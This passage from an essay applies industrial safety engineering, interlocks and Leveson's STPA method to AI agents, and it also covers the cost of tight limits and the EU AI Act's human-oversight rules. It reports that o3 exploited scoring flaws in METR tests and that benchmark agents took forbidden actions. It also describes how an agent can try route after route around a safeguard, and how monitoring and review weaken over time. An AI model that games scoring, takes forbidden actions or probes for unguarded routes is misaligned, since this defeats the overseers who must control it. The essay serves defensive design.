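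An agent's limited ability is best treated as a temporary assumption, which a company may reasonably rely on if someone writes it down and tests it again before each upgrade. Elimination in the full sense removes whatever the agent could harm. For example, an agent that practises on invented customer records cannot leak real ones, however capable it becomes.

### Harm that depends on meaning

An interlock depends on a condition that a device can sense, and much of the harm an agent can do involves no such condition. McDermid and colleagues give the example of AI that recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. An infusion pump could block any dose above a fixed maximum, but no switch can sense whether a smaller dose is right for the patient, and too little of a drug may be as dangerous as too much.

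This objection is largely correct, and it limits what we can expect from the analogy. Engineers can still put a hard limit around the judgement, as the pump's maximum does, so that a mistake stays within known bounds. They can also check what the agent does instead of what it thinks. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* takes the second approach to creative work, where nobody can write a rule for a good result. A draft letter has no effect until the agent sends it, and at that point the harness can check the recipient, the attachments and whether someone approved this exact text.

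Neither measure shows whether the letter is true or kind. A search can confirm that a cited case exists, but the case may not support the argument. The last safeguard against such harms is a human or automated reviewer. The hard constraints around the reviewer can only reduce the number of decisions and the harm from a wrong one.

### Agents look for other routes

Unlike petrol, agents sometimes look for gaps in a safety system, because it blocks an action they need to reach the goal someone gave them. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* cites tests by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, in which OpenAI's o3 exploited flaws in the scoring in 30.4% of runs on a set of research tasks. o3 dates from 2025, and later models are more capable.

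An agent that looks for ways around a safeguard undermines the probability arithmetic more than the interlocks. Suppose a company's network has 100 ways of sending a file out, and one of them is unguarded. A program that picks a way at random succeeds once in 100 attempts on average, but an agent that tries each way in turn always succeeds. Figures for failure on demand, such as those that fuel depots use, describe unintentional demands, so they don't apply to an agent that responds to a blocked attempt by trying another way.

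Industry's experience is still relevant because factories have always had people who look for ways around safeguards. Like many agents, they usually do it to get a job done. Industry's remedies were to give people a legitimate way to do the work and to make the safeguards hard to reach. An agent that has a permitted way to finish its task has less reason to search for a forbidden one, although the agents in AuthorizationBench always had a permitted way and some still did what was forbidden.

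Safety engineering also overlaps with computer security, which has dealt with deliberate opponents from the start. Leveson (2026) writes in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* that her method covers intentional as well as accidental causes, because it starts from the loss and works back through every way of reaching it. That helps a designer find an unguarded route before an agent does. Other methods transfer less well. Carlucci and colleagues used one that traces how ordinary variation in people's work can add up to an accident, and they note that it assumes nobody is deliberately working against the controls.

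The fourth question matters most for a determined and capable agent, because one open route can let it bypass several good safeguards. A few limits at points that every route must pass through, such as the service's own credential check, are therefore more useful than many limits on separate tools.

### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Traditional safety engineers mostly try to stop parts from failing and to put barriers between one failure and the next. Leveson argues that this approach misses accidents in which every part does what its designers intended.

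Her example is the explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, in 2014. It happened during a restart after maintenance:

1. Operators warmed the reactors with a liquid called ethylbenzene. Everyone believed it could not react with the catalyst pellets inside. Tests had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated them.
2. The two did react, and the reaction produced gas.
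3. The liquid in a separation vessel rose too high. An automatic protection system shut the outlet to the flare, which burns off waste gas, to keep liquid out of it.
4. The gas could no longer escape either, so the pressure climbed.
5. The operators thought the reactor was starting too slowly. They had no reading of how fast the temperature was rising, and they added heat.
6. The pressure rose faster than the relief devices could release it, and the reactor exploded.

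The protection system would rate well in the table above. It did not depend on human judgement and worked exactly as its designers intended. It also helped cause the explosion, because protecting against one hazard made another worse.

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes similar trouble with aircraft, where an interlock that blocks a dangerous action may also block it when it is the safe thing to do. Thrust reversers slow a plane after landing but are dangerous in the air, so software blocks them until sensors show that the plane is on the ground. In one accident, the wheels slid on a very wet runway, the sensors did not register a landing, and the plane ran off the end. In Moscow in 2012, another plane's sensors failed to register a soft touchdown in a crosswind. The pilots expected the reversers to deploy and increased engine power, which pushed the plane forward into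 an embankment.

Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, which may be a person, a program or a manager, acts on its model of the system, and feedback keeps that model up to date. An accident can follow when the model is wrong, even if every device works. She calls this account of accidents STAMP. The method built on it, STPA, has four steps: name the losses to avoid and the hazards that lead to them, map who controls what, list the control actions that could be unsafe, and work out how each could happen.

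Several groups have applied the method to advanced AI. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) argues for doing so on the grounds that an AI company's safety depends on how its filters, monitors, identity checks and incident plans interact, and studying each alone may not reveal those interactions. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, add that the AIs in a system might create a hazard even if every one of them operates exactly as trained.

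Carlucci and colleagues offer the most concrete results. One unsafe action they identify is a shutdown command that arrives too late because the warning waited in a queue or the company took too long to decide. They used public descriptions from companies that review agents' work after a session ends. The monitor's risk score may therefore arrive after a colleague has accepted the code.

They also describe a slow decline with no single fault. Staff grant exceptions to permission rules and never withdraw them. They drop a monitoring rule because it has not caught anything. The agent submits more code each month to the same number of reviewers, who read its explanation before or alongside the code and tend to confirm that explanation. Each step is reasonable, but each weakens the controls. The table would not show this decline because it rates each safeguard separately and on a single day.

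We can accept most of Leveson's argument and still keep the interlocks. Her approach depends on enforcing limits, and she defines risk by how well the controls can enforce them. According to *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), STAMP's preferred remedy is to redesign the system to remove the hazard, which is also the first choice in the older hierarchy. Leveson adds a second stage after the safeguards are sorted, in which someone has to ask how each one affects the others when it acts, and which beliefs about the system would make it dangerous. The catalyst at Moerdijk resembles a model upgrade because a test had justified an assumption that a later change made false.

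How much STPA adds in practice is uncertain. Leveson and Thomas wrote in 2018 that in every comparison it had found everything the older methods found, and more. In 2026 Leveson wrote that there are very few scientific comparisons with HAZOP, the process industry's usual method. In the one she rates highest, an expert HAZOP team at a fertiliser plant produced 436 recommended actions, most of them about interlocks, alarms, procedures and similar measures. The team missed a requirement for a gas supply valve that later contributed to a hydrogen fire.

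The evidence for AI is thinner. Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents about a generic company and have not confirmed that the problems they identified occur. They add that other analysts might draw the system differently and find other hazards. Barrett and colleagues do not address whether a model's goals match its users', and they say it is an open question whether the method would be useful for much more advanced AI. *Unsafe at any AUC* also leaves open whether STAMP will be as useful for AI as it has been in other fields.

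### What tight limits cost

An agent that can only read files in an empty folder is nearly useless, even though it is very safe. People want agents that can handle jobs nobody specified in advance, and every hard constraint rules out some of those jobs. If the limits are too tight, users may give the work to a less restricted agent, which leaves the company less protected than looser limits would have.

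How much a limit reduces an agent's usefulness depends heavily on where it is placed. Suppose a company wants an agent to answer 200 customer emails a day. If the agent is banned from sending anything, a person has to check and send 200 drafts a day and will soon stop reading them. If the mail server lets the agent reply only to people who have written in the past week, and blocks attachments, the agent can do nearly all of the job. It can still send a rude or mistaken reply, but it cannot email the whole customer list or send a confidential file as an attachment.

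An agent repairing a failing production system needs access that could also make the failure worse. A hard constraint on the harmful action would also prevent the repair, so the remaining options are to make the action reversible, supervise the agent closely, or not use an agent for the job. None of the industrial cases shows how to avoid this choice. Maintenance crews face it whenever they have to bypass an interlock to fix the machine behind it.

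### What European law asks of people

The EU's AI Act relies on human supervision for the systems it classes as high-risk. Under the current text of *Article 14*, published by the European Commission, providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret and override their output, and stop them in a safe state. Before anyone acts on a match from remote biometric identification, two competent people must each confirm it, though the law allows exceptions in policing, migration and border control.

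None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets the start date at 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Late technical standards were one reason for the delay, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Many everyday agents will probably fall outside the high-risk class.

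Most of these duties make a human check possible but not reliable. A stop button is a physical or software control, but someone has to notice the problem and press it in time. Awareness of automation bias is probably a weak remedy on its own. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the law for focusing on providers, which leaves design and the work setting poorly covered as causes of the bias. The employer who deploys the system usually decides how many cases a reviewer must clear in an hour.
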